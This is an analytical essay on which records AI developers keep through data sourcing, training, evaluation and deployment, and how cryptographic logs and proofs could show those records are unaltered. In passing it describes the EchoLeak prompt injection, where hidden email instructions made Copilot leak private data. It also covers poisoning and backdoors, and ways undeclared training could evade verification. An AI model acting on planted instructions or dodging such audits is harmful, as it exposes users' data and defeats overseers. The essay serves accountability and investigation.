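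The memo's reference to human "decisions" and "warnings" is notable because companies most often leave that material in chat messages. Still, the memo is about companies that use AI, and the department states that it will not regulate development or deployment generally. AI developers also use AI, often more than anyone, so the questions could apply to a case like Anthropic's police tip if one ever led to a criminal investigation. They are poorly suited to a case where the fault lies in how somebody chose training data three years earlier.

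### The duties compared

| Instrument | Stage covered | What to record or report | How long to keep it | Does it bind? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 12, 19 and 26 | Deployment | Automatic event logs | At least six months | Yes, from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| AI Act, Article 18 and Annex IV | Data sourcing to later updates | Description of data, design, tests and changes | Ten years | Yes, from the same dates |
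| AI Act, Annex XI | Data sourcing to evaluation | Description of a general-purpose model, its data and training | Ten years for EU representatives of non-EU providers; otherwise no period in the Act | Yes, since August 2025 for new models |
| AI Act, training-content summary | Data sourcing | Public summary of sources | No period in the Act | Yes, since August 2025 for new models |
| AI Act, Article 73 | After an incident | Report to authorities; no early alteration of the system | No period for evidence | Yes, in practice from the high-risk dates |
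| General-Purpose AI Code of Practice | Data sourcing to later updates | Model documentation, key risk decisions, incident information | Ten years for documentation; five for incidents | Only by signature |
| ISO/IEC 24970 and EN 18229-1 | Deployment | Events, errors and interventions | No general period | No |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Whole life cycle | Data origin, design and event logs, as the organisation selects | The organisation decides | No |
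| SB 53, RAISE Act and SB 315 | Mainly evaluation, release and incidents | Safety frameworks and incident reports | In SB 53, five years for redacted material | Yes; New York and Illinois from 2027 |
| NIST, NSA and CISA guidance | Training and evaluation of agents | Evidence of control incidents | Not a legal duty | No |
| Justice Department memo | Mainly use of AI | Enough for a reliable account | No period | No |

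### Records that no binding rule secures

The binding rules in the table require developers to describe how they sourced data and trained the model. Developers may still delete most of the material that an investigator would use to check that description or to find a cause of an incident that its writer didn't know about.

None of these laws and standards requires a data manifest that lists each training item with its source and fingerprint. LAION could clean its dataset because it had stored fingerprints for another purpose, but a developer that complied fully with Annex XI might not have any. Developers also don't have to log what each processing step removed, or keep complete fine-tuning sets with their prompts. If a developer used one model to generate training data for another, no rule clearly requires it to record the generating model's exact version and system prompt.

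The position is similar for saved models. Because OpenAI had kept the previous version of GPT-4o, it could compare that version with the flattering one and restore it within a day. A developer has strong commercial reasons to keep its last working version for a while, but much less reason to keep the separately adjusted models that it combined into an update. An investigator would need those models to find out which change caused the harm. A developer must also describe what a model is designed to optimise, but could do so without giving the weight of each reward signal or saying which parts of the model's output the scoring system could see.

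The rules cover decisions and tests most unevenly. High-risk systems will need signed test reports, and signatories to the Code track key decisions about systemic risk. Outside those areas, once a product is released, its developer can discard testers' warnings, the full transcripts of internal tests and, for a chatbot that isn't a high-risk system, the edit history of the system prompt. xAI could date the change to Grok's prompt to about 3:15 a.m., but none of these rules clearly required it to keep that information.

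The different retention periods make this worse. Suppose an investigator opens the hospital case in 2031, three years after the firm released a version that the high-risk rules cover. The firm must keep its description of the cleaning script for several more years, but it may have already deleted the script, the CVs it processed, the resulting model and the log of the nurse's rejection. The investigator could read that the firm removed "incomplete" applications, but could not test whether that was why the tool rejected the nurse.

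## A minimum set of records for each stage

Requiring developers to keep everything might not be a practical way to fill these gaps. The US government tried something similar with its own computer systems in 2021, when it ordered agencies to keep large volumes of security logs. Federal News Network's *OMB revamps cyber event logging requirements* (2026) reports that Congress's auditors found 20 of 23 agencies had missed the deadline. The government withdrew the order in May 2026. The White House budget director's replacement memo, *Ensuring Effective and Efficient Agency Logging and Network Visibility* (Vought, 2026), says that keeping vast amounts of data "without clear utility" had proved neither feasible nor cost-effective for most agencies.

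The new memo bases its logging requirements on what an agency must be able to find out, such as who performed an operation, which data an attacker changed or destroyed, and how the attacker got in. Agencies must collect the logs that help answer these questions and keep them searchable for six months and retrievable for a year.

### A test for what to keep

A standard for AI development could start from the possible causes of an incident. The minimum set of records would then include every field that investigators need to confirm or rule out a plausible cause.

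A record of how much weight each reward signal had in the GPT-4o update passes this test. One plausible cause of the flattery is that the new thumbs-up signal counted for too much, and nobody could check this without that record. A record of each chip's temperature during training generally fails the test, though companies have other reasons to log their hardware, since crashes waste training time. *L4* (2025), a study of failed training jobs, cites an average loss of 1.5 hours of training per hardware failure, plus 5 to 10 hours for recovery. But these logs mostly help investigators find out why a run stopped, and rarely why the finished model gives bad advice.

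Developers should apply the test to the whole set of records. Suppose a developer could regenerate a cleaned dataset exactly from the raw files and the cleaning script. It could delete the cleaned dataset, or keep it and delete some of the raw files, depending on which causes it needs to check. If it tested each record separately, it might wrongly conclude that it could delete both the cleaned dataset and those raw files.

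"Plausible" also needs a limit, or developers could dismiss awkward causes and investigators could demand any record they liked. A reasonable rule is to include causes that have contributed to a documented incident or that researchers have demonstrated in an experiment. This covers poisoned documents and misapplied penalties, but it will miss new kinds of failure until someone documents or demonstrates them. When a suspected cause is spread over trillions of words, as in Anthropic's theory about stories of evil AI, "confirm" can only mean making that explanation much more likely.

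### Proposals to build on

Ezell and colleagues come closest to applying such a test, though their subject is AI agents. They distinguish system factors (such as training data and the code around a model), contextual factors (such as an ambiguous task or a malicious web page), and cognitive errors (such as overlooking an instruction). They match 18 kinds of information with the factors each can reveal. Users' prompts can reveal only contextual factors, change logs only system factors, and a model's written reasoning all three.

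They illustrate this with EchoLeak, a flaw that researchers found in Microsoft's office assistant, Copilot. An attacker could hide instructions in an email and make Copilot disclose private data without the user doing anything. Copilot may have mistaken the instructions for the user's, or it may have identified them as malicious and followed them anyway. Investigators would need Copilot's reasoning and the prompts it received at each step to tell which happened. They would also need the change log for Copilot's defences to judge whether Microsoft's repair was adequate.

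The list covers development in much less detail. Only one of the 18 kinds of information, system documentation and change logs, describes how the developer trained the model. Ezell and colleagues largely follow the AI Act on what that documentation should contain, and the Act mostly requires descriptions.

Sidhu and colleagues propose five guidelines for making a system traceable:

- M3.1: record inputs, outputs, model versions and settings while the system runs.
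- M3.2: keep a complete, time-stamped record of changes, including fine-tuning, safety filters, access to tools and approvals for deployment.
- M3.3: preserve outside reports that help to identify or corroborate an incident.
- M3.4: document technical and organisational changes after deployment.
- M3.5: control access to the records and make any tampering detectable, which the next section discusses.

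M3.2 would cover the edit to Grok's system prompt and whether anyone approved it. But Sidhu and colleagues explicitly exclude monitoring before deployment, so a developer could follow all five guidelines and still have no record of how it built the first version.

Other proposals start from the components. A datasheet, for example, is a standard description of a dataset, covering who compiled it, how and why. It helps people decide whether to use the data, but it doesn't describe individual items.

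A software bill of materials (SBOM) is a machine-readable list of the components in a program. When someone discovers a flaw in one component, companies can search their lists to see whether they use it. In May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published voluntary minimum elements for AI SBOMs. They include each model's version, producer, training properties and lineage, including any earlier models that the developer fine-tuned or distilled it from. They also include a fingerprint of the model file, so an investigator can check that a saved copy is the right one. If a producer gives no version, whoever compiles the list should enter "unknown" rather than leave the field blank.

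For datasets, Morgan Lewis' *US CISA G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026) lists provenance and sensitivity among the elements. Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Cyber Agencies Issue New SBOMs for AI Guidance* adds that the dataset elements apply to data from the model's whole life cycle. With such a list, the hospital could quickly check whether its scoring tool derives from a model with a known backdoor. The list would not show why the firm chose that model or what happened in testing.

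*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021) requires a log that documents and justifies all key decisions during training. One example entry gives a classification threshold and the reason for it, which was to keep false positives in the development data below a certain number. This is a good model for decision records because a later reader can check the reason against the data.

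### Fields for each stage

The table combines these proposals with the cases in earlier sections. Fields, or parts of fields, marked "Synthesis" follow from those cases, and none of the proposals specifies them.

| Stage | What to record | Causes it helps to confirm or exclude | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data sourcing | Address, retrieval date and fingerprint of each item | Poisoned or illegal material | G7 Cybersecurity Working Group for files and models; synthesis for individual items |
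| Data sourcing | Script for each processing step, with counts before and after for relevant groups | People or subjects missing from the data | Synthesis |
| Data sourcing | For data written by a model: its exact version, system prompt and other modifications | Traits passed on by another model | G7 Cybersecurity Working Group for the model; synthesis for the prompt and modifications |
| Training | Starting checkpoint, code version, settings and restarts | Mistakes in code or settings | G7 Cybersecurity Working Group in outline; synthesis for detail |
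| Training | Data mixture and order | Data that took effect at a certain point | Synthesis |
| Training | Complete fine-tuning sets, with prompts and instructions to human raters | Harmful side effects of narrow training; biased feedback | Ezell and colleagues in outline; synthesis for complete sets |
| Training | Each reward signal, its weight and what the scoring system could read | Flattery; concealed shortcuts | Ezell and colleagues for learning methods; synthesis for detail |
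| Evaluation | Full list of tests, with results and actual conditions, including network access | Faults that nobody tested for; unsafe test conditions | Synthesis |
| Evaluation | Test transcripts and testers' warnings | Unintended actions; known risks | Synthesis |
| Deployment | Release decision, options, evidence and approver | A risk that someone accepted or overlooked | *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* for reasons; Sidhu and colleagues for approval |
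| Deployment | Inputs, outputs, times, model version and settings | Misuse; poor integration | Ezell and colleagues; Sidhu and colleagues |
| Deployment | Tools used, their versions, actions and errors | Faulty tools; instructions planted by an attacker | Ezell and colleagues |
| Deployment | History of system prompts and safety filters | Mistaken or unauthorised edits | Sidhu and colleagues |
| Updates | Previous version and every change in the update | A change that introduced a fault | Ezell and colleagues; Sidhu and colleagues |
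| Updates | Saved copies of both versions and of any separately adjusted models | Changes that caused harm only in combination | Synthesis |
| All stages | Person or AI agent behind each key choice, with the agent's version and instructions | Poor instructions or supervision | Synthesis |

Most of the synthesis is in the stages before release, where the existing proposals are least detailed. Developers have also had the least chance to criticise this part, so some fields may be harder to collect than they look.

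The table leaves out many records. Developers would not have to keep every chat message, only those cited in a decision record or containing a tester's warning. They could also discard failed experiments, unless an experiment contributed data, settings or parameters to a released model, or someone relied on its results in a key decision. Some failed experiments need to be kept because people often choose a setting after seeing the alternatives fail.

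Developers should keep development records longer than most runtime logs. Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping complete activity logs for an initial period and extending that period if an investigation needs them. When they wrote, Anthropic normally kept inputs and outputs for 30 days, and for up to two years after detecting a violation of its policies. For development records, it makes more sense to start the retention period when a version goes out of use. Otherwise a developer could delete the records of an old model while customers still relied on it.

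### Decisions made by AI agents

AI now writes most of the code at the leading labs, so an agent may well have written a given cleaning script or reward function. In some research systems, agents already run much of the training process.

*AutoTrainess* (2026) describes one such system and includes a template for its log. After each round of work, the agent records what prompted the round, the sources it consulted, the method and settings, the exact result and the location of the files. It also marks whether the round was completed, failed or blocked.

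A good journal doesn't guarantee that anyone acts on it. In *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (2026), agents kept a journal they could add to but not edit. During one run, an agent noted that fine-tuning had levelled off at 102 to 103 correct solutions out of 164 programming problems. An evaluator then wrote "ABANDON FURTHER SFT" (supervised fine-tuning) and predicted that more of it would bring only marginal gains. The run continued with more fine-tuning anyway.

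This would be serious if the advice had been about safety. An investigator who saw only the journal might assume the agent had stopped, and one who saw only the training runs wouldn't know that anyone had advised it to. The record therefore has to link each important recommendation to the action that followed, with a reason if the two differ.

It also has to identify the person who set the task or approved the result. Suppose an agent wrote the script that removed nurses' CVs with missing years. If it was told to delete incomplete records, the fault may lie with whoever gave that instruction. If it was told only to "clean the data", the agent chose the rule, and the investigator would need to find out whether anyone reviewed it. An investigator could also run the same agent version on the same instructions 100 times to see how often it made that choice, which would be impossible with a human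 programmer.

An agent's own explanation is weaker evidence, because a model's written reasoning can leave out what drove its behaviour, as Google's accidental penalty showed. The US cybersecurity agency CISA takes a similar view. Its August 2026 guidance on federal logging treats an AI system's output as derived data, to be kept with a link to the original record so that people can review and challenge it, according to *CISA's logging guidance works beyond government* (Zorz, 2026). An agent's summary of a training run could help an investigator find the right log, but the developer would still have to keep the log.

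### From a harmful answer to one source

In another invented case, a hospital chatbot gives a nurse the usual dose of a drug as 50 mg instead of 5 mg, and a patient falls ill. The hospital reports the answer to the developer, and an investigator works backwards from it.

1. The runtime log identifies the model as version 7.3 and contains the full input, including the system prompt. The investigator runs the saved model on the same input and gets the same answer. It gives the same dose with no system prompt and no documents from the hospital, so neither is needed to produce the error.
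2. According to the lineage record, the developer made version 7.3 by fine-tuning version 7.2. The older version gives the correct dose, which points to the fine-tuning.
3. The record of the training run lists a saved copy for every 500 steps. The error first appears between steps 1,500 and 2,000. Each step used 64 examples, so the investigator now has 32,000 to search.
4. The drug's name occurs in 41 of them, and 38 give the dose as 50 mg. The manifest traces all 38 to one scanned leaflet, which the developer retrieved on 11 February and used to generate practice questions.
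5. The developer also kept the scan. The dose on it is 5.0 mg, so the text-recognition software must have missed the decimal point.

To check this explanation, the developer can fine-tune version 7.2 again without the 38 examples, or with the dose corrected. If the error disappears, that is about the strongest evidence the developer can get for the explanation. The developer can also search its other datasets for numbers that the same software misread.

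If the developer had kept only the extracted text, the investigator would probably have blamed the leaflet's publisher. If the manifest had listed the source only as "medical leaflets", the investigator could not have found the scan to compare. Each of these fields belongs in the minimum because, without it, the investigator could not tell which of two plausible causes was the right one.

The drug's name makes this an easy case. Text searches often fail to find the source when the wording has changed. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* explains that each renamed variable breaks a passage of code into short pieces that many unrelated files share. Even if nobody could identify the exact document, lineage records and saved copies would still let an investigator narrow the search to a stage of training.

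A real training record illustrates another difficulty. Marin, a project started at Stanford to build fully open models, published a detailed account of how it trained a 32-billion-parameter model. Towards the end, the model did surprisingly badly on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. It scored about 22 points below the weakest model in the comparison with one standard prompt, but did reasonably well with another format.

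The team traced this to a file called test.json in its maths data, which contained questions from the test. Training on test questions normally raises a score, but the leaked copies used a different format from the standard prompt, and its unfamiliar markings seem to have confused the model. The team had already changed its code to remove the file, but the training computers still had an old copy of the data.

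Anyone who checked only the latest code would therefore have ruled out the true cause. The manifest must list the files that the training run actually read, so software should compute the fingerprints on the training machines.

The Marin team then went back to a saved copy from step 160,000 and trained again with cleaner maths data and a new shuffling method. The GSM8K score rose from 54.7 to 69.1. The team made both changes together and later added some programming data, so the scores can't show how much each change helped. The model was also weak on a harder maths test, and the team had no reason to think that leaked questions were responsible.

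### How much storage the records need

A manifest is small compared with the text it describes. A training set of 10 billion documents and 15 trillion tokens would take about 60 terabytes (TB), at about four bytes per token. At 100 bytes per entry, its manifest would take 1 TB. A common type of fingerprint uses 32 of those bytes, which leaves 68 for the date, a processing code and a compressed web address. With full addresses and a second fingerprint for the original file, an entry might need 300 bytes and the manifest 3 TB.

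The table gives rough figures for a large developer. The prices are based on an assumed rate of $20 per terabyte per month for one copy, and exclude backups, retrieval and staff.

| Record | Assumptions | Size | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data manifest | 10 billion documents, 100 bytes each | 1 TB | $240 |
| Training text | 15 trillion tokens, 4 bytes each | 60 TB | $14,400 |
| Saved models | 100 copies, a trillion parameters each, 2 bytes per parameter | 200 TB | $48,000 |
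| Test transcripts | 481 million, as in Anthropic's search, at 100 kilobytes each | 48 TB | $11,500 |
| Runtime logs | A billion requests a day, 4 kilobytes each, kept for 180 days | 720 TB | $172,800 |

The total is about $250,000 a year, more than two thirds of it for runtime logs. Some of the assumptions behind this estimate could be far too low. Transcripts of agents that work for days can be much longer than 100 kilobytes, a copy from which training can resume takes several times as much space as the parameters alone, and images and video would need far more storage than text. Even if the total were ten times higher, a company that can afford to train a trillion-parameter model could afford it.

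Most of these records could be kept in cheaper storage, since an investigator can usually wait a day for a training set from three years ago. CISA's guidance, as Zorz describes it, separates data that must be immediately searchable from data that only needs to be retrievable.

The order of the training data takes almost no space to record if a formula generates it. Marin first used a formula that puts item (*a* × *x* + *b*) mod *N* at position *x*, where *N* is the number of items, *a* and *b* are fixed numbers, and "mod *N*" means the remainder after dividing by *N*. With *N* = 10, *a* = 3 and *b* = 2, the order is 2, 5, 8, 1, 4, 7, 0, 3, 6, 9. Anyone with the three numbers and the list of items can work out what the model trained on at any point.

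That formula was a poor way to shuffle. If *a* is very small compared with *N*, the model trains on neighbouring items together, and these are often alike. Near step 190,000, the Marin team saw a lasting shift in the model's error on training data, but not in its error on separate test data. They suspected the shuffle and replaced the formula with a better one, which also needs very little storage.

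For removed documents, counts for each processing step and a random sample of the removed items should usually be enough. If a developer discards nine out of ten documents it collects, a manifest of everything would grow to 10 TB. Storing that is affordable, but most entries would be for duplicates and spam.

### Current logging practice

Marin is good evidence that a small team can keep most of the records for data sourcing and early training. Google Open Source Blog's *Training Marin 32B* (2025) reports that one researcher kept the training run going over a summer while working mostly on other projects. Software logged the settings, code versions, datasets, measurements and output files of every experiment. The records stayed intact even when the team switched to different chips and changed the model's architecture partway through.

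The records are detailed enough to reveal small mistakes. At step 72,233, the team added a safeguard against unusually large changes to the parameters, but accidentally disabled it from about step 74,000 to step 80,000, which may have made training less stable. Without a dated history of the settings, nobody would have had reason to suspect this.

The project also keeps something close to decision records. Marin's *Selected Experiment Reports* links experiments to the discussion behind them, the data and a report on the run. It often adds a short conclusion, such as that Llama 3's tokenizer was the best option. The hand-edited list covers only experiments with at least one run or report, so it isn't a complete history.

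Marin hasn't tested the rest of the table. The team had not yet turned the 32-billion-parameter model into a chatbot, so it had no human ratings or reward signals to record. It also had no customer data to protect and could publish the training data.

Ordinary projects seem to record much less. *Logging Requirement for Continuous Auditing of Responsible Machine Learning-based Applications* (Foalem, Da Silva and colleagues, 2025) examined 85 projects on GitHub. All used software libraries for purposes such as fairness, privacy or explaining a model's output, so their developers were probably more careful than most. In a sample of 340 lines of code that write to a log, 73.2% recorded no metric and mainly produced debugging messages. Another 14.1% recorded training settings, 5.0% the model's performance and 4.4% its parameters.

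These percentages count lines of code, and a single line can save all the settings of a run. The researchers also excluded some set-up commands, including one that developers often use to store settings automatically. The percentages may therefore understate how much the projects record. Still, the study found that developers did not log measures of fairness or privacy, even though their code could calculate them. Asked whether their logging supported responsible AI, one developer answered, "In no way, because the top-down commitment is missing." Only 22 of 2,735 people replied to the survey, too few to tell how common that view is.

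The leading labs probably record far more, because they constantly compare and restart runs. Google could study an old training run and OpenAI could restore an old model only because they had kept them. A standard would mostly require these companies to connect their existing records and not delete them too early. Their main new work would be writing the decision records.

### Cost, box-ticking and small developers

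That work takes staff time, which may cost more than storage. If a developer makes 500 key decisions a year and each takes half an hour to record, that comes to 250 hours, or about six weeks of one person's work. This is manageable only if "key" is defined narrowly, for example as decisions to release a model, change what training rewards, exclude a category of data, or go ahead despite a warning.

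A greater danger is that people fill in the forms without recording anything useful. *Model Reporting for Certifiable AI* (2023) describes an AI assessment catalogue of more than 100 pages. Its recommendations are organised under six kinds of risk, so developers have to consult all six to check their data. A shorter list would help, but developers could still fill it in badly.

A better check would be to pick a harmful or odd output at random and give the developer a week to trace it to a model version, a training run and the relevant data. This would quickly reveal missing links and unreadable files. As Zorz notes, CISA warns that a properly connected log can still be useless in an incident if it arrives late or lacks key details. The drill is less likely to expose a misleading decision record. Employees who expect a court to read their notes may write bland ones, and the best safeguard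 is to keep the test results and warnings they had at the time.

Some of the fields will become obsolete. In *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence* (2026), the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI already expects the G7's list to change. Sidhu and colleagues give the example that a classification based on technical methods from before the transformer, the design behind today's language models, would now put most incidents under "other". An AI standard could deal with this by following the US government's arrangement, in which the memo sets out what agencies must be able to find out, and CISA keeps the technical detail in a separate document that it reviews at least once a year. The standard could require developers to be able to establish what training rewarded, and leave the list of fields to an annex.

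Small developers have less to record. Someone who fine-tunes an open model on 5,000 examples needs to keep the examples, the settings, the fine-tuned model and a fingerprint of the original model. Software could save all of these automatically at the end of the training run. The full set of fields would make sense only for models that many people use or that, like the hospital's scoring tool, help make important decisions about people.

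Open models still create two difficulties. Once someone has downloaded a model, only the deployer can supply runtime logs. And a small developer's lineage record can be no more complete than the records of the model it started from. If the original developer has deleted its files, later developers have to enter "unknown" for the training data.

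## Showing that the records are unaltered and complete

The developer holds nearly all of these records, and after an incident it may have reasons to change them. Suppose the firm in the hospital case produces a decision record dated 12 January, in which the release manager writes that returning nurses scored badly because the test was faulty. An investigator would want to know four things:

- whether anyone has edited the record since
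- whether the manager wrote it on 12 January or after the first complaint
- whether the test really was faulty
- whether the firm has left out another record, in which a tester disagreed.

A record can be unaltered, made when claimed, true and complete, and it can have some of these properties without the others. People who call a log "tamper-proof" often mean only that it is unaltered. Cryptography can prove that, and come close to proving when the record was made, at almost no expense. Truth and completeness are much harder to establish because software can't determine from a log whether its author was honest.

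### Hashes, chains and trees

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length, called a hash (the "fingerprint" of earlier sections). SHA-256, a common hash function, produces 32 bytes. The same file always gives the same hash, but changing a single comma gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same hash. If the firm gives a regulator the hash of its decision record in January and the record itself in June, the regulator can hash the record and compare the two results. If they match, nobody has edited the record since January.

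A hash doesn't reveal the text of a long document, but someone can work out a short one by guessing. If a record contains only "approved" or "refused", the regulator could hash both words and see which result matches the record's hash. To prevent this, the developer can add a long random number to the record before hashing it, and keep the number with the record.

For a log with many entries, the developer can build a hash chain, in which each entry contains the hash of the previous one. Editing entry 1 changes its hash, so it no longer matches the hash stored in entry 2. Correcting entry 2 changes its hash in turn, creating a mismatch with entry 3, and so on to the end. A developer could still recompute the whole chain in seconds, so the chain is only useful if someone outside the company already has its latest hash.

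Chains are also clumsy for large collections, since proving that an early entry belongs to the chain means working through all the later ones. A Merkle tree avoids this. The developer hashes every document, then hashes the results in pairs, then hashes those results in pairs, until one hash is left, called the root. With eight documents, there are eight hashes at the bottom, then four, then two, then the root. To prove that document 3 is in the tree, the developer supplies the document and three hashes, and the investigator does the rest:

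1. Hash document 3, and combine the result with the hash of document 4. This gives the hash for documents 3 and 4.
2. Combine that with the hash for documents 1 and 2, which gives the hash for the first four.
3. Combine that with the hash for documents 5 to 8, which gives the root.

If this root matches the one the developer published, document 3 was in the collection. Each doubling of the collection adds only one hash to the proof. A proof for a manifest of 10 billion documents, which is between 2^33 and 2^34, needs 34 hashes of 32 bytes each, or about 1.1 kilobytes. The proof reveals none of the other documents.

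Such a proof can show that a document is present, but a developer accused of training on a poisoned document wants to show that it is absent. The developer can deny having the document. To check the denial, an investigator needs all 10 billion document hashes, which take up 320 gigabytes and fit on an ordinary hard drive. The investigator can recompute the root from them, confirm that it matches the published one, and then search for the suspect document's hash. The search will miss the document if the developer's copy differs by even one space, or if the developer added random numbers before hashing. Without the random numbers, anyone with the list, including copyright holders, could test whether text they own was in the training set, which developers may not want.

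### Lodging a commitment before anything goes wrong

A developer could publish the root of its data manifest when training starts and the root of its decision log every evening. Each published root is a commitment, so the developer cannot secretly rewrite the records after an incident, because the new version would have a different root.

A commitment shows that a record existed by a certain date, but not when the author wrote it. If the firm lodges only one root, on 30 June, a note dated 12 January could have been written on 30 June. Lodging a root every day would reduce the uncertainty to a day. The firm could also write two versions of the note on 12 January, commit to both, and later produce whichever is more convenient. The best defence is a single numbered log, so that an investigator can ask for every entry from that week. The firm would then have to produce both versions or explain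 why one is missing.

A similar system already works on the web. Browsers rely on certificates, issued by companies called certification authorities, to confirm that a site belongs to, say, a bank. A wrongly issued certificate could help an attacker impersonate the bank. Under Certificate Transparency, authorities submit certificates to public logs built as Merkle trees, and site owners can watch the logs for certificates they never requested. *RFC 9162*, the specification for version 2.0 by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, also describes a short proof that no earlier entry was changed or removed as a log grew. In its example of a log that grows from four entries to seven, the proof is a single hash. Browsers are meant to refuse certificates that aren't in a log, which gives authorities a strong reason to submit them.

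The logs help people detect bad certificates but don't stop anyone from issuing them. Between February 2024 and August 2025, the authority Fina issued twelve unauthorised certificates for 1.1.1.1, an internet address that Cloudflare uses for a public service. Zhang (2025) raised the alarm in *Incident Report* on 3 September 2025, when three of the certificates were still valid. Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) reports no evidence that attackers exploited them. Still, the first certificate had existed for about a year and a half before anyone told Cloudflare.

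It would be harder to watch an AI developer in this way. Certificates are public, so a site's owner can recognise a false one, but outsiders can learn nothing from the root of a private training log until someone entitled to demand the underlying records does so. Whoever runs a log might also show different versions to different people, which is why Laurie and colleagues treat each log as a trusted third party. A developer could reduce this risk by depositing the same root with several organisations that compare what they received. Hospitals and other deployers could act as browsers do and refuse any model version that arrives without a commitment.

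### False entries and missing ones

If the firm's cleaning script removed 4,000 CVs and an employee enters 40, the false figure still gets a valid hash. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) describes a fairly thorough training ledger that contains commitments to the dataset and the starting model, followed by entries for the documents used in each step and the resulting parameters. But its checks establish only that the entries are intact and traceable, not that the training took place as described.

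Hashes can't reveal a run that was never logged. If an engineer fine-tunes version 4.2 over a weekend without logging it, every hash in the log still matches. Deletion is a bit easier to catch, because the commitment shows that the file once existed. Nobody can recover the file from its hash, but the developer has to explain where it went.

### Signing each processing step

One way to make log entries harder to falsify is to have computers write them. A computer that runs a cleaning script can record hashes of the script, its input and its output, and add a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. An investigator can then compare the hashes to confirm that each step's output was the next step's input.

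A signature only shows whose key produced it. If the firm's staff control the key, they can sign a false statement. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a system for recording training runs that retires each key after a single entry, so someone who obtains the current key can't use it to rewrite earlier entries.

Another option is confidential computing, in which a chip runs a program in a sealed-off area and signs a statement about what it ran, using a key the developer can't read. *AViD Workshop 2026* notes that outsiders then have to trust the company that designed and made the chip, and that protection against sophisticated physical attacks is usually limited. Current versions are also typically impractical for the largest models, whose parameters take up several terabytes. Size shouldn't be a problem for a script that cleans CVs, so data processing is probably the best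 place to start.

### Checking a training run against its records

The most obvious way to check a training record is to repeat the training, which takes as much computation as the original run. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, looked for a method that takes less. They define a "proof of training data" as any procedure that lets a developer convince a verifier of which data produced a model. In their own procedure, the developer gives the verifier the data, the code and a series of saved copies of the model.

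A model predicts a text unusually well just after training on it, and this advantage then fades. The main test relies on this pattern. If the developer trained on the data it declared for the seventh segment of the run, the improvement should appear in the copy of the model saved after that segment. If the developer skipped much of the data or faked the copy, the pattern is weak or missing. The order of the data also depends on a hash of the whole dataset, so changing one character would reshuffle everything. A developer therefore can't easily take a finished model and construct an innocent-looking dataset to match.

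This test can't find extra data that the developer kept secret, because the verifier doesn't know which texts to try. To find such data, the verifier has to retrain some segments and compare the results. In one experiment, retraining revealed a 5% addition to a single segment. But Choi and colleagues acknowledge that the method would miss a modest amount of data added to a few segments, and that it can't detect backdoors. It also doesn't apply to reinforcement learning, so it wouldn't help with a case like the GPT-4o update.

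Liu and Sharma's software comes much closer to what an investigator needs. It runs alongside the training program and records fingerprints of the data, and of the model before and after each step, in a signed hash chain. After each step is recorded, a random draw determines whether it is repeated and the results compared, so a cheating developer doesn't know in advance which steps will go unchecked. The data fingerprints cover short overlapping passages, so a verifier can search for a fragment of text without having the exact file.

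Repeating 1% of the steps almost always detected undeclared data at the levels that earlier research found effective for poisoning. But the undeclared data in these tests was spread evenly through the run. The chance of repeating at least one affected step is about 92% (1 − 0.99^250) if 250 poisoned documents each affect a different step, but 1% if they all affect the same step.

The fast version of the system also has to run on the developer's own machines. It uses a deliberately scrambled program and assumes that the developer can't forge or modify it, which is a lot to assume about a leading AI company. A more secure version would replace this program with a zero-knowledge proof, which shows a verifier that a statement is true without revealing the private data behind it.

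*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) distinguishes three kinds of such proof: that a committed model produced a given output, that every training step used the committed data, and that the training had some narrower property. The first could confirm that the copy of version 4.2 the firm gives an investigator is the one that rejected the nurse. The second would be more valuable but is much slower. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) describes how to prove that each batch of fine-tuning examples came from a committed manifest. This would rule out undeclared examples in that run, but it couldn't show that the manifest gives the true source of the declared ones. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) notes that proofs of training reveal the training method, which is often a trade secret.

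Speed is the main obstacle. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier system that needs about 15 minutes to prove one training step of a small image-recognition network. The paper's own system avoids this problem by proving a test result instead of the training steps. The developer commits to a finished model, the auditor then chooses the test questions, and the developer proves how well the model did on them. Because the commitment comes first, the developer can't adjust the model to suit the questions. The proof doesn't show which data the model learned from.

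In *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (June 2026), Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang propose a design for verifying the training of the largest models. They warn that a developer who makes all the commitments itself could invent a consistent set for computations that never ran. In their design, an independent device therefore hashes the traffic between the training machines, and the developer must prove that randomly chosen steps match that traffic. They expect a working prototype to take about three years and list thirteen open problems.

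| Method | Largest model | Cost | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choi and colleagues | 1 billion parameters; main experiments at 124 million | 1.3% of training compute, plus any retraining | Small additions, backdoors, slight edits to the parameters |
| Liu and Sharma | 2 billion | Up to 19% more time and 11% more memory | Changes confined to a few steps; a forged recording program |
| Liang and colleagues | 13 billion | 131 seconds for the operations covered | Anything about the training data |
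| Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues | Not yet built; costed for 405 billion | Estimated 2–10% of the training budget | Reinforcement learning, which the design doesn't cover |

Proofs of fine-tuning may become practical sooner. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite VeriLoRA, a system that proves one step of LoRA fine-tuning on a 13-billion-parameter model in about 250 seconds. At that rate, 100 steps would take about 7 hours to prove, and 10,000 steps about a month. A few thousand examples can be enough to misalign a model, so proofs for short runs would already be useful.

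### Looking for runs that nobody logged

These methods all start from a run the developer has declared. To find an undeclared run, an investigator can compare the log with the computing power the developer used. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) calls this compute accounting. If declared work accounts for nearly all the use of a group of chips, those chips can't also have carried out a large undeclared training run.

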